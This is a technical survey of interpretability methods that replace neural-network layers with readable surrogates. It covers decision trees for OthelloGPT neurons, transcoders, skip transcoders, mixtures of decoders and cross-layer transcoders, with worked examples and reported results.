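Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when three facts, a, b and c, are all true and 0 otherwise, and each fact is independently true half the time. The activation is 1 in an eighth of the cases, so its variance is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64. Splitting on a creates one group in which the activation is always 0 and another in which it is 1 a quarter of the time, with a variance of 3/16. The second group holds half the rows, so the remaining variance is 3/32, or 6/64, which is 1/64 less than before. Splitting on an unrelated fact would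 remove nothing, so the method picks one of the three relevant facts. A split on b then leaves 4/64, and a split on c leaves 0. R² rises from 1/7 to 3/7 to 1, so the last split contributes more than the first two together.

A known weakness of choosing one split at a time is that it can miss facts that matter only in combination. If a neuron fires when exactly one of two facts is true, and each is true half the time, splitting on either one alone removes no variance, so the method may pass over both.

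The Othello trees had a maximum depth of four, so each path from the top to a leaf tests at most four facts, and each tree has at most 16 leaves. The method did not split groups of fewer than 100 rows or create leaves with fewer than 50, which stops a tree from fitting individual unusual positions.

### From a tree to a written rule

A tree with 16 numerical predictions is still hard to read, so the researchers turn it into a rule. They first sort the leaves into "on" and "off" with Otsu's threshold, the cutoff that minimizes the variance within the two groups. If five leaves of similar size predict 0, 0.1, 0.3, 2.1 and 2.6, the cutoff falls between 0.3 and 2.1.

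Each path to an "on" leaf is an AND, because a position reaches the leaf only if it passes every test on the way. A position that reaches any of the "on" leaves counts as on, so the complete rule is an OR of ANDs, which logicians call disjunctive normal form. For a neuron that detects two ways of capturing from C0, it could read:

(C0 is empty AND D1 is yours AND E2 is mine) OR (C0 is empty AND C1 is yours AND C2 is mine)

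A raw path through a tree may establish that E2 is not yours and then that it is not empty, without testing whether it is mine. The researchers' program replaces these two conditions with "E2 is mine". It also removes redundant conditions, such as "E2 is not empty" when the path already includes "E2 is yours".

Once every neuron has a rule, a user can also search from patterns to neurons. The user enters a pattern, such as C0 empty, D1 yours and E2 mine, and the program lists the neurons whose rules the pattern satisfies. The rules omit the activation's size, so two "on" leaves that predict 2.1 and 2.6 become equivalent.

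### How closely the trees matched

In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%, which the paper rounds to "roughly half") had an R² above 0.7. Neurons that the trees fit well were most common in layers 5 and 6, where the 2024 group had found many of its pattern detectors. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods have different starting points.

More data would probably not have changed the results much. The researchers fitted trees of depth 8 to predict whether each neuron was on or off, using between 60 and 30,000 games, and counted the neurons with an F1 above 0.7 on 500 other games. The count had almost stopped growing by 6,000 games.

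Two simpler methods, lasso and RIPPER, used the same 320 facts as the trees. Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets most of them to zero and leaves a short weighted sum. RIPPER is an older algorithm that learns a list of AND rules for a yes-or-no outcome. The trees had higher R² scores than lasso and higher F1 scores than RIPPER.

### What a shallow tree can express

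The win over lasso says something about the neurons, because trees and weighted sums are good at different things. Take the three-fact AND again. A tree with three splits reproduces it exactly. The best linear fit is (a + b + c − 1)/4:

| Facts true | Share of cases | Activation | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 |

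Its mean squared error is 1/16, or 4/64. The variance is 7/64, so R² is 1 − 4/7 = 3/7, or about 0.43.

If a neuron's activation is instead the number of true facts among ten, again independent and each true half the time, a linear fit with a weight of 1 on every fact is exact. Each fact contributes a variance of 1/4, for a total of 2.5. A path in a depth-4 tree fixes four facts and leaves six unknown, with a variance of 1.5. The tree's R² is therefore 1 − 1.5/2.5 = 0.4, however well one chooses the splits. Reaching 0.7 would take a depth of seven and 128 leaves, and an exact match would take 1,024 leaves.

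Tan and colleagues prove general results of this kind. For sums of smooth functions, the number of examples a tree needs grows at least exponentially with the number of relevant inputs, even if an oracle chooses the splits. They attribute this to each leaf averaging only its own examples and using no information from other leaves. They also prove a separate bound for binary inputs.

The trees' higher scores therefore suggest that many OthelloGPT neurons are closer to an AND of a few facts than to a weighted sum of many. A neuron can approximate either one because the residual stream represents the board linearly. If a, b and c are facts coded as 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b + c) is their sum, and changing only the constant gives ReLU(a + b + c − 2), which is their AND. The neurons that the trees fit well seem to have a high threshold, so they stay near zero until several conditions hold together.

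The comparison doesn't show that a tree is the best simple description of such a neuron, because it omits a natural third candidate, a weighted sum followed by GELU (OthelloGPT's nonlinear function). This candidate has the same form as the neuron, and with ReLU in place of GELU it would fit both of these examples exactly.

The depth limit also affects the count of 913. An AND of five facts is a clear rule, but a depth-4 tree can test only four of them. If the facts were independent and each true half the time, the tree's R² would be 15/31, or 0.48, and the neuron would fall below the 0.7 cutoff. Real board facts are neither independent nor evenly split, so the figure will differ. Five-part ANDs are not unusual in Othello, because a move that encloses three discs in a line involves five squares, and the paper lists them among the things its trees may miss. Neurons above the cutoff can still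 have up to 30% of their variance unexplained, so some may do more than their rule describes.

### Overlap with the neurons' weights

A tree can get a high R² from facts that only correlate with the ones the neuron uses, so the researchers compared the facts in each surrogate with the neuron's input weights. They measured the cosine similarity between those weights and the probe directions for mine, yours, empty, flipped and just played on every square. They counted a fact as one the neuron uses if its similarity was more than two standard deviations from the average.

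Two scores measure how well the facts a neuron's weights point to match the surrogate's most important facts. Containment is the share of the first set that also appears in the second. The Jaccard index is the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either. If the weights point to three facts and a tree uses those three plus one other, containment is 1 and the Jaccard index is 0.75. Decision trees scored higher than lasso and RIPPER on both measures.

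This is better evidence of mechanistic faithfulness than R² alone, because the weights were not used to fit the trees. However, it concerns only which facts matter, and a tree could still combine the right facts in the wrong way.

A tree also does not describe what a neuron does after it fires, even if it accurately predicts when the neuron fires. The researchers ranked neurons by how well the fact "the latest move flipped G2" predicted their firing. Two of the top four wrote "G2 is yours" into the residual stream, and the other two had different functions related to G2.

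### Putting the trees into the network

The researchers then replaced neurons in either the first few or the last few layers with the trees fitted to them. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, and its KL divergence from the original stayed low. Setting the same neurons to zero or to their mean activation caused a sharp drop in performance, most of all in layers 5 and 6. The mean is a demanding baseline, so the trees preserve information the model uses.

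The experiment replaced only neurons that had already passed the 0.7 cutoff. In layer 5, the other 1,135 neurons ran unchanged. The researchers also left out layer 7, which they say seems to do a final clean-up that simple rules don't explain well. This fits the finding that pattern neurons in layer 7 suppress legal moves. The test is a useful check that trees can replace the neurons they predict well, but it doesn't show that they can replace a whole MLP layer.

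The test is easier still because the trees read the true board instead of the residual stream. Even if trees in the early layers damaged the model's representation of the board, the trees in layers 5 and 6 would still receive the correct board, so errors could not build up from tree to tree as they do in a chain of transcoders.

For early layers, the true board may also include facts that the model hasn't finished computing. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe for flipped discs had an F1 of 0.75 at layer 0 and 0.97 at layer 5. A layer-1 tree that splits on "the latest move flipped D3" uses more accurate information about that flip than is available to the neuron.

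The researchers also tested trees that take probe readings from inside the model as input. These predicted the neurons about as well as the true-board trees, so the good fits probably don't depend on perfect information. But the researchers used the true-board trees in all the later experiments, so nobody has shown how a network would perform if its trees relied on its own representation of the board.

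### Removing the neurons behind a pattern

The ablation test described in the previous section compares two patterns that make the same move legal. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose one diagonal and one straight pattern of three squares, at equal distances from the centre, and randomly assigned one as the target and the other as the control. From 500 games, they selected positions that contained only one of the two patterns, then zeroed the neurons whose rules matched the target.

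| Effect on the move | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The last three rows give the share of positions in which the move's probability fell that far. Every row shows a larger effect when the target pattern is present, so the rules identify neurons with a specific role. On the 48 squares, the effect is about 10 times as large when measured by how often the probability fell below 1%, but only twice as large when measured by the average fall. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* summarises the effect as 5 to 10 times stronger, which matches only the bottom two rows for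 the 48 squares. The researchers excluded the other 12 squares, which surround the central four, after seeing weak results there. With all 60 squares, every ratio in the table is below 4.

The absolute effect was also modest. Even on the 48 squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of the target positions. Ablation affected the ranking of moves even less. In one example, it cut a legal move's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) from 8.6 to 4.0, but illegal moves had logits of about 2.2, so the model still ranked the legal move above them. Over all 60 squares, accuracy in the target positions fell only from 99.996% to 99.4%.

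The researchers infer that the model has other ways of predicting these moves. In one possible example, Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 on, the model sometimes gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so cruder cues may be enough to predict them. The model may also use neurons that respond to the pattern but whose decision trees fit poorly, since the search would not reliably find them.

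### The case of flipped discs

Rules work best for legal-move patterns. The evidence is less favourable for the earlier step of computing which discs a move flips. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), a bachelor's thesis project, tested whether individual neurons follow flipping rules.

The idea came from neurons such as L1N1411. Judging by its weights, this neuron fires when the opponent moves to F5, G6 or H7 and captures the discs along the diagonal as far as C2, which is already "yours". Maar defined a rule by the square at the far end of the line, the direction and the number of discs to flip. He assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied than when it didn't. GELU's lowest value is about −0.17, so he took a difference of this size to mean that the neuron was active only under the rule.

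For each move, he kept the neurons assigned to the rules that applied and set all others in the layer to their mean. If the flipping rules were right, the remaining neurons should have changed the model's record of flipped discs in the same way as the full layer. They did no better than a layer with every neuron set to its mean, except in later layers, where many neurons had not been ablated. The method worked for L1N1411 in the position where Maar had found it.

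Maar calls this "mild evidence" against the view that individual neurons perform interpretable rules. He notes that his criterion for assigning neurons could have been stricter, that his code may contain a bug, and that he tested one narrow family of rules. That family excludes the rule for L1N421, for instance, which requires only that B4 and C4 be occupied. His test was still stricter than any that the decision trees faced, because he removed everything outside the proposed explanation. The comparable test for layer 5 would keep the 913 neurons with good trees and ablate the other 1,135.

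*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites Maar for a different finding, that circuits its rules don't cover, mostly in the attention layers, carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. Maar proposed that attention heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, with extra weight on moves that flipped it. A simplified version of this mechanism agreed with the real attention layers about a disc's colour 81.8% of the time. He considers it a rough approximation, but if it is broadly right, the attention layers do some of the board tracking, and a surrogate of an MLP layer would not capture that part.

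The tree paper also acknowledges that single neurons may be the wrong unit of analysis, which would fit the theory of superposition. One way to avoid this problem is to fit trees to an Othello model's sparse features, as a later section describes.

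## Transcoders and mixtures of decoders as replacement layers

If single neurons are the wrong units, a surrogate can instead learn its units from data. A transcoder does this, and it has become the usual surrogate for MLP layers in language models. Two groups had proposed the idea earlier, as "predicting future activations" and as "MLP stretchers", but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to explore it in detail, in 2024. Later designs have a much lower error, mostly because they use dense matrices for part of the computation, and these are hard to interpret.

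### Training a transcoder

Training a transcoder requires no labels. Researchers run the original model on ordinary text and record the MLP layer's input and output vectors for hundreds of millions of tokens or more. They then train the transcoder to predict the output vector from the input vector. For GPT-2 small, whose MLP layers have 3,072 neurons each, Oldfield and colleagues used transcoders with 24,576 features.

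In the loss given in the first section, a larger λ strengthens the sparsity penalty, which gives fewer active features and a larger error. The penalty also has a side effect. Suppose that a single feature, with a decoder vector of length 1, has to produce an output of size y. Its activation z minimises

(y − z)² + λz

and the minimum is at z = y − λ/2. With y = 1 and λ = 0.2, the feature outputs 0.9, although 1 would be exactly right. The penalty therefore weakens features that ought to be fully on. It also leaves a loophole, because doubling the length of a decoder vector and halving the activation keeps the output the same and halves the penalty. *DifFRACT* closes the loophole by resetting every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step.

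Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, dropped the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Researchers can then choose the number of active features directly, and no penalty shrinks the activations. Ameisen and colleagues kept a penalty but applied tanh, which levels off at 1, to each activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vector. Once a feature is clearly active, increasing its activation barely raises the penalty, so the penalty comes closer to counting the active features.

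### Connections that don't depend on the input

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when it does. Suppose that feature i belongs to one layer and feature j to a later one. On a given token, feature i contributes

z_i × (d_i · e_j)

to the input of feature j, where z_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is its decoder vector and e_j is the encoder vector of feature j. Only z_i depends on the text. The dot product stays the same for every input, so a researcher can compute it without running the model at all.

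If d_i = (2, 0, 1) and e_j = (1, 5, −1), their dot product is 1, so an activation of 3 raises the input of feature j by 3. Another feature with decoder vector (0, 1, 0) has a dot product of 5 with e_j, so it has five times the effect per unit of activation. Researchers can use the same method to compare the effects of Polish and English surnames in the example from the first section.

The neurons of a plain MLP layer also have this property, since each one reads along one vector and writes along another. But so many neurons are active at once, and so many are polysemantic, that the products are of little use. SAE features and transcoder features are both easier to interpret than neurons, but of the two, only transcoder features have such products across an MLP layer.

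The same calculation works for the model's input. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each token's starting vector shows which tokens would directly activate the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list a de-embedding. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the top entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

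The researchers tested how reliable such readings are by trying to work out what certain features do without seeing any text that activates them. In one case, they knew only that a feature in the ninth layer fired strongly at position 37 of some text. They traced its inputs to features for a semicolon at position 37, a year at 36, a surname at 35 and an opening bracket at 31. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside citations, and only then looked at the text. The feature's strongest activations included the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Hiding the text keeps researchers from reading their expectations into the weights, but a handful of such cases is too few to estimate how often the method fails.

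The formula covers only the direct path between two features at the same token. A path through an attention head also depends on where the head attends, which varies with the text. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer by a factor that depends on the stream's current values, so the products are exact only when that factor is held fixed.

A more serious problem is interference. Millions of features share a space with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair has a nonzero dot product, including pairs that never fire on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of its largest weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. They got a more sensible list by multiplying each weight by

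E[z_i z_j] / E[z_j]

which is the average activation of the source feature i, weighted towards tokens on which the target feature j is strong. This correction has its own faults. Some tiny weights rise to the top because the two features often fire together. A feature that reliably keeps another one off hardly registers, because the two are almost never on at once. The weights may not depend on the input, but finding the ones that matter still takes data.

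### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs of the MLP output in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They measured the model's loss with each surrogate in place on 3.2 million tokens and plotted it against the average number of active features. Transcoders did as well as SAEs or better in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger ones. They did so even though SAEs have an easier task, since an SAE's input is already the correct output. However, the researchers chose the learning rate by testing only transcoders, so better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed them. *DifFRACT* later made the same comparison at three depths of an image generator, using the same architecture and training setup for both. Transcoders again matched SAEs or did slightly better.

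To compare the readability of transcoder and SAE features, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features of each kind at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. The SAE reconstructed the MLP layer's input, so both sets of features were computed from the same vectors. They shuffled all 100 features and judged each one by the text that activated it most strongly, without knowing whether it came from the transcoder or the SAE.

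| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pattern | 41 | 38 |
| Possible pattern | 8 | 8 |
| No pattern | 1 | 4 |

With 50 features on each side, a difference of three is well within chance. The test suggests that transcoder features are about as readable as SAE features, at least at their strongest activations. The larger difference was that 16 of the readable SAE features, but only 6 of the readable transcoder features, seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context.

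They also compared transcoder features with neurons on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be above 37. For both the features and the neurons of layer 10, they kept the ones that varied most across the prompts and set the others to zero. When they kept up to about 23 units, the features preserved more of the model's ability than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally, caused a sharp drop. Even the complete transcoder performed worse than the original layer. This experiment covered only one task in one layer. A later section describes a broader comparison with neurons, which found that many transcoder features are near-copies of neurons.

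### Skip transcoders

A transcoder with few active features has trouble imitating an operation that affects every direction at once, even a simple one. Suppose an MLP layer halves its input, so that MLP(x) = 0.5x. While a particular set of 32 features is active, the transcoder's output can vary in at most 32 directions, but the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. A single matrix with 0.5 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere would compute this function exactly.

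Paulo and colleagues therefore added a matrix that connects the input directly to the output:

f(x) = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

They call this a skip transcoder. W_skip starts at zero and changes during training along with the other weights.

To measure readability, they had a language model write an explanation of each feature. The same model then used the explanation to judge which of 100 text fragments activated the feature. Half did, so guessing would give a detection score of 50%. The table also shows the percentage increase in the model's loss with each surrogate in place.

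| Model | Active features | Detection, SAE | Detection, transcoder | Detection, skip | Loss rise, SAE | Loss rise, transcoder | Loss rise, skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7 | – | 83.8 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7 | – | 79.4 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
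| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8 | – | 79.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Skip transcoders beat SAEs on both measures in every row. Only Pythia-160M also has a plain transcoder for comparison, so the effect of the linear path can be seen only there. Adding the linear path cut the loss increase by about 40% with 32 active features and 60% with 64, and detection scores rose by two to four points.

The plain transcoders, however, raised the loss more than the SAEs did, contrary to the earlier comparison, and their loss got worse when the number of active features doubled from 32 to 64. A transcoder that can use 64 features should do at least as well as one limited to 32, so some of these differences probably reflect how well individual training runs went.

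A skip transcoder gets its lower error by putting part of the function in a dense matrix, W_skip, which has about 10 million entries per layer in Llama 3.2 3B. The detection scores cover only the sparse features. In the halving example, a skip transcoder could have no error while its features contributed nothing, and explanations of those features would be useless for understanding the layer. This is an extreme case, since real MLP layers are not linear. But Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of W_skip to future work, so the good detection scores apply to an unknown share of what the layer does.

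The linear path also complicates the tracing of connections. A feature in layer 3 can now influence a feature in layer 5 through the skip matrix of layer 4, without activating any feature there. Its effect per unit of activation is still a fixed number,

d_i · e_j + (W_skip d_i) · e_j

but the number of such routes doubles with every layer in between. Paulo and colleagues expect that tracing methods can handle this, which seems right, though a route through a dense matrix has no readable steps along the way.

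McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) nonetheless adopted the design in *Gemma Scope 2*, releasing skip transcoders for all layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Mixtures of decoders

Oldfield and colleagues' mixture of decoders switches whole sublayers on and off, each with a full, dense output matrix, whereas a transcoder switches single features, each with one output direction. They call the sublayers experts, as in mixture-of-experts models, but a single mixture-of-decoders layer has tens of thousands of them.

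For an input x, the layer first computes a dense hidden vector h = φ(Ex), with as many units as the original MLP layer. A gate then computes a = TopK(Gx), which selects K of the N experts and gives each a strength a_n. Each selected expert multiplies h by its own matrix W_n, and the layer adds up the results:

MxD(x) = Σ a_n W_n h

Storing a separate matrix for every expert would be impossible in practice. The version for GPT-2 small has 21,490 experts, and each matrix has 3,072 × 768 entries, for a total of about 51 billion. The whole of GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters. The solution is to factorise the matrices. All experts share one matrix D, and each has a vector c_n of 768 scaling factors, so that

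W_n = diag(c_n) D

Each expert's matrix is D with each row multiplied by the corresponding number in that expert's scaling vector. D and the scaling vectors together have 768 × (21,490 + 3,072) entries, or about 19 million. With E and the gate, the layer has 37.7 million parameters, the same as a transcoder with 24,576 features.

The factorisation also makes the layer quick to run, because the sum simplifies to

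MxD(x) = (Σ a_n c_n) ⊙ (D h)

The layer computes an ordinary MLP output, D h, and multiplies each entry by a factor that the active experts determine. Suppose D h = (2, −1, 3) and two experts are active. One has strength 1 and scaling vector (1, 1, 1), and the other has strength 2 and scaling vector (0.5, 0, −1). The sum of the scaling vectors, each multiplied by its expert's strength, gives the factors (2, 1, −1), so the output is (4, −1, −3).

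Oldfield and colleagues prove that W_n has the same rank as D if none of the factors in c_n is zero. Even a single active expert can therefore produce outputs that vary in as many directions as the original layer's, which a transcoder with a few active features can't do.

They trained 60 replacement layers in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3.2 3B, comparing mixtures of decoders with transcoders and skip transcoders at several values of K. The mixtures had the lowest loss at every K in all four models, and their loss changed little as K fell. Their reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. Another 48 layers, trained at other depths, gave the same ranking. The transcoders had as many parameters as the mixtures, and the skip transcoders had slightly more. However, they trained all the layers on 480 million tokens, while Paulo and colleagues used 8 billion, so the transcoders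 may have been undertrained.

### How readable an expert is

K's small effect is also a reason for caution. E and D form a dense MLP of the same size as the original. If they were exact copies of the original matrices, and one expert with a scaling vector of ones had a strength of 1 on every token, the mixture would reproduce the layer perfectly with a single active expert but explain nothing about it.

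Oldfield and colleagues found that one shared expert emerges by itself in trained mixtures and performs a common base transformation, leaving K − 1 experts to handle what is specific to each token. They compare its role to that of the skip matrix. They could also train mixtures without a shared expert, with slightly worse performance, but those mixtures still use the dense E and D.

K means different things in the two designs. The output of a transcoder with 32 active features is a sum of 32 fixed directions and a constant, whereas the output of a mixture with 32 active experts is a dense MLP's output adjusted by 32 scaling vectors. Comparing them at equal K unfairly favors the mixture if a small K is meant to give the reader less to understand.

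The difference shows up in the connections between layers. An expert's contribution to a later unit with encoder vector e_j is

a_n × (c_n ⊙ e_j) · (D h)

This depends on every entry of h. The weights alone give 3,072 numbers, one for each hidden unit, whereas a transcoder gives only one. To interpret these numbers, a researcher would have to understand the hidden units, which have no sparsity constraint and are probably as polysemantic as ordinary neurons.

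The evidence that experts are interpretable is mostly about when they activate. On 34 tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news article, the best single experts predicted the answer about as well as the best transcoder features. Experts also performed about as well as transcoder features in the steering test described earlier. But strengthening an expert adds a multiple of W_n h to the output, so its effect changes from token to token, whereas strengthening a transcoder feature always shifts the output in the same direction.

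An expert's activations therefore seem about as easy to interpret as a feature's, but its effects seem harder to interpret. Experts could still describe the original layer better if it really applies different linear maps in different contexts, because a transcoder would need many features to imitate each map. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues developed a closely related design at about the same time in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, though they describe their results as preliminary.

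### Replacing all the MLP layers of a language model

Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer in an 18-layer language model with the cross-layer transcoder described earlier. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so the prediction for layer m is

ŷ_m = Σ_{k ≤ m} W_dec^(k→m) z_k

where z_k holds the feature activations at layer k. The largest version had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, 30 million features gave an error of 21.7% with 235 active.

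The largest 18-layer version gave the 50% top-token agreement reported earlier. Separate transcoders for each layer did worse with the same total number of features. Larger transcoders did better, but their features became narrower. For example, Haiku completed 12 prompts with "during", and no feature was active on all 12.

A replacement that agrees with the original model half the time is of limited use for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the correction terms mentioned earlier and call the result the local replacement model. For each prompt, they run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors, and the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They then hold these constant. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the uncorrected version the full replacement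 model.

Suppose one entry of an MLP output is 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.6. The error term is then 0.4, and adding it makes the corrected output exactly 5. If a researcher suppresses an earlier feature and the transcoder's prediction falls to 3.6, the error term stays at 0.4 and the corrected output becomes 4.0, whatever the real layer would have output. The exact match on the original prompt is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because a transcoder that always output zero would also match exactly once its error terms were added.

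A useful measure of a replacement layer's fidelity is the share of a prediction that its error terms account for. Ameisen and colleagues trace influence backwards from the predicted token through the features. Every path ends either at a prompt token or at an error term, which has no inputs of its own. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence traced back to the prompt with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% with per-layer transcoders. The rest came from error terms, which nobody can interpret. In a harder case, the model refused a request for malware in which the letters of the request were scrambled. Almost everything active on the scrambled tokens was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal.

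Experiments on the original model gave the traced connections some support. When the researchers removed one feature and measured the change in another, the size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the traced influence. The method does not explain how attention patterns arise. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", it can show that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

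Cross-layer features shorten the traced paths, which is convenient but may be misleading. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers. If the original model passes the signal along step by step, the shorter path misrepresents how it works.

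The sparsity penalty can encourage a cross-layer transcoder to represent a multi-step computation as single steps. If a feature in layer 1 causes another in layer 2, a per-layer description has two active features, but one cross-layer feature can write both outputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small network that computes known logical functions, where the transcoder replaced multi-step computations with sums of single steps that gave the same results. The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

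Cross-layer transcoders also need a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Circuit Tracer, an open-source library implementing the method, first used per-layer transcoders and later added cross-layer ones, according to Neuronpedia, an interpretability website.

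### Replacing 32 MLPs in an image model

*DifFRACT* tested a chain of transcoders in FLUX.1[schnell], the four-step image generator. The model's first 19 blocks have separate MLPs for text and image. The researchers trained a transcoder for each MLP in the first 16 blocks, 32 in all, and gave each one the current step as an extra input. After training, the transcoders' FVU was between 0.04 and 0.30 for the image MLPs and between 0.001 and 0.011 for the text MLPs.

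They then replaced all 32 MLPs at once, without error terms, and generated images for 512 prompts. Before conversion to pixels, the compressed images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original model's. The images kept the composition, object positions and style, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

Image generation magnifies small differences, so a similarity of 0.78 is better than it looks. When the researchers added error terms and froze the attention patterns at the first step only, the two models differed only by rounding errors, yet the similarity was 0.985. However, the results include no ablation baseline, so it is unclear how high the similarity would be without the 32 MLPs. The replacement was also only partial, since three of the first 19 blocks and all 38 later blocks ran unchanged.

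The same researchers tested whether the traced connections provide useful information beyond which features are active. FLUX often draws a stop sign red even if the prompt specifies white. Across eight such prompts, 36% of images had the requested colour. Suppressing one feature for red regions raised this to 56%. Also suppressing three features that the connections linked to it raised the figure to 82%, while suppressing the three that most often fired with it instead gave 77%. The difference was not statistically significant. Suppressing the linked features destroyed the object less often, in 14% of images against 22%, but the gap was only 2.5 points when a vision-language model judged the same images. In a related model, FLUX.1[dev], the linked features had a clearer advantage. Suppressing them corrected the colour in 82% of the images that had been wrong, against 63% for the features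 that most often fired together.

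## Decision trees fitted to sparse features of an Othello model

If superposition makes many neurons hard to describe, decision trees should fit better once a transcoder or SAE has separated the overlapping features. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, fitted trees to such features on a smaller version of Othello. Some of the trees match their features almost perfectly. But the scores probably overstate how well many of the trees would predict features in ordinary games, and they don't show that sparse features follow rules more closely than neurons do.

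### The model and its sparse layers

Zhang's model plays Othello on a 6 × 6 board. It has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, a residual stream of width 128 and 512 neurons in each MLP layer. Zhang trained it on about 5.7 million games of random legal moves. In a position with K legal moves, an average of 99.62% of the model's K most probable moves are legal. This measure is more lenient than the all-or-nothing accuracy described earlier, because nine legal moves out of ten count as 90% rather than as a failure. Linear probes that classify squares as mine, yours or empty are 79.0% accurate after layer 0 and 98.0% after layer 4, so this model also represents the board.

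Zhang deliberately used a small model. Surrogates of large language models always lose some performance, so when a feature makes no sense, researchers can't tell whether the cause is the model, the surrogate's design or too little training. Zhang wanted sparse layers accurate enough to rule out the surrogate's design and too little training.

For each layer, Zhang trained a transcoder to replace the MLP and an SAE to reconstruct the residual stream after the layer. Both can represent up to 8,192 features and use JumpReLU, which passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. Each feature has its own learned threshold, so the number of active features can vary. Simple positions activate about 15 features, and complicated mid-game positions activate about 40. In early experiments with TopK, which fixes the number of active features, the features were much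 harder to interpret.

With any one of these 12 sparse layers in place, the model's accuracy stayed within 0.33 percentage points of the original. The number of features that ever fired, out of 8,192, ranged from 532 in the layer-3 SAE to 5,156 in the layer-5 SAE. On average, between 10 and 45 features were active per token in layers 0 to 4, compared with 228 in the layer-5 transcoder and 256 in the layer-5 SAE.

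### How closely the trees matched

Each tree predicts only whether a feature is on or off. Its inputs are about 700 yes-or-no facts that Zhang defined by hand. They cover the disc on each square (labelled both as black or white and as mine or yours), the discs the last move flipped, the last six moves and the squares played so far. They also include summaries, such as the stage of the game, the state of the corners and the number of legal moves. Zhang tried trees up to 10 questions deep and kept the shallowest one that reached an F1 of 0.99, or the best one if none did.

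| Layer | Transcoder features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | SAE features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 617 | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 714 | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 663 | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 351 | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 460 | 10.2% | 59.1% |
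| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 4,108 | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Zhang emphasises that the share of features with an F1 above 0.99 falls steadily with depth. Fairly good fits remain common, however. With a cutoff of 0.90, the transcoder's share is higher in layer 5 than in layers 2, 3 and 4, and the SAE's share peaks in the middle of the network. Zhang adds that most of the layer-5 trees above 0.90 are too deep and complex for a person to understand, which limits their value as explanations.

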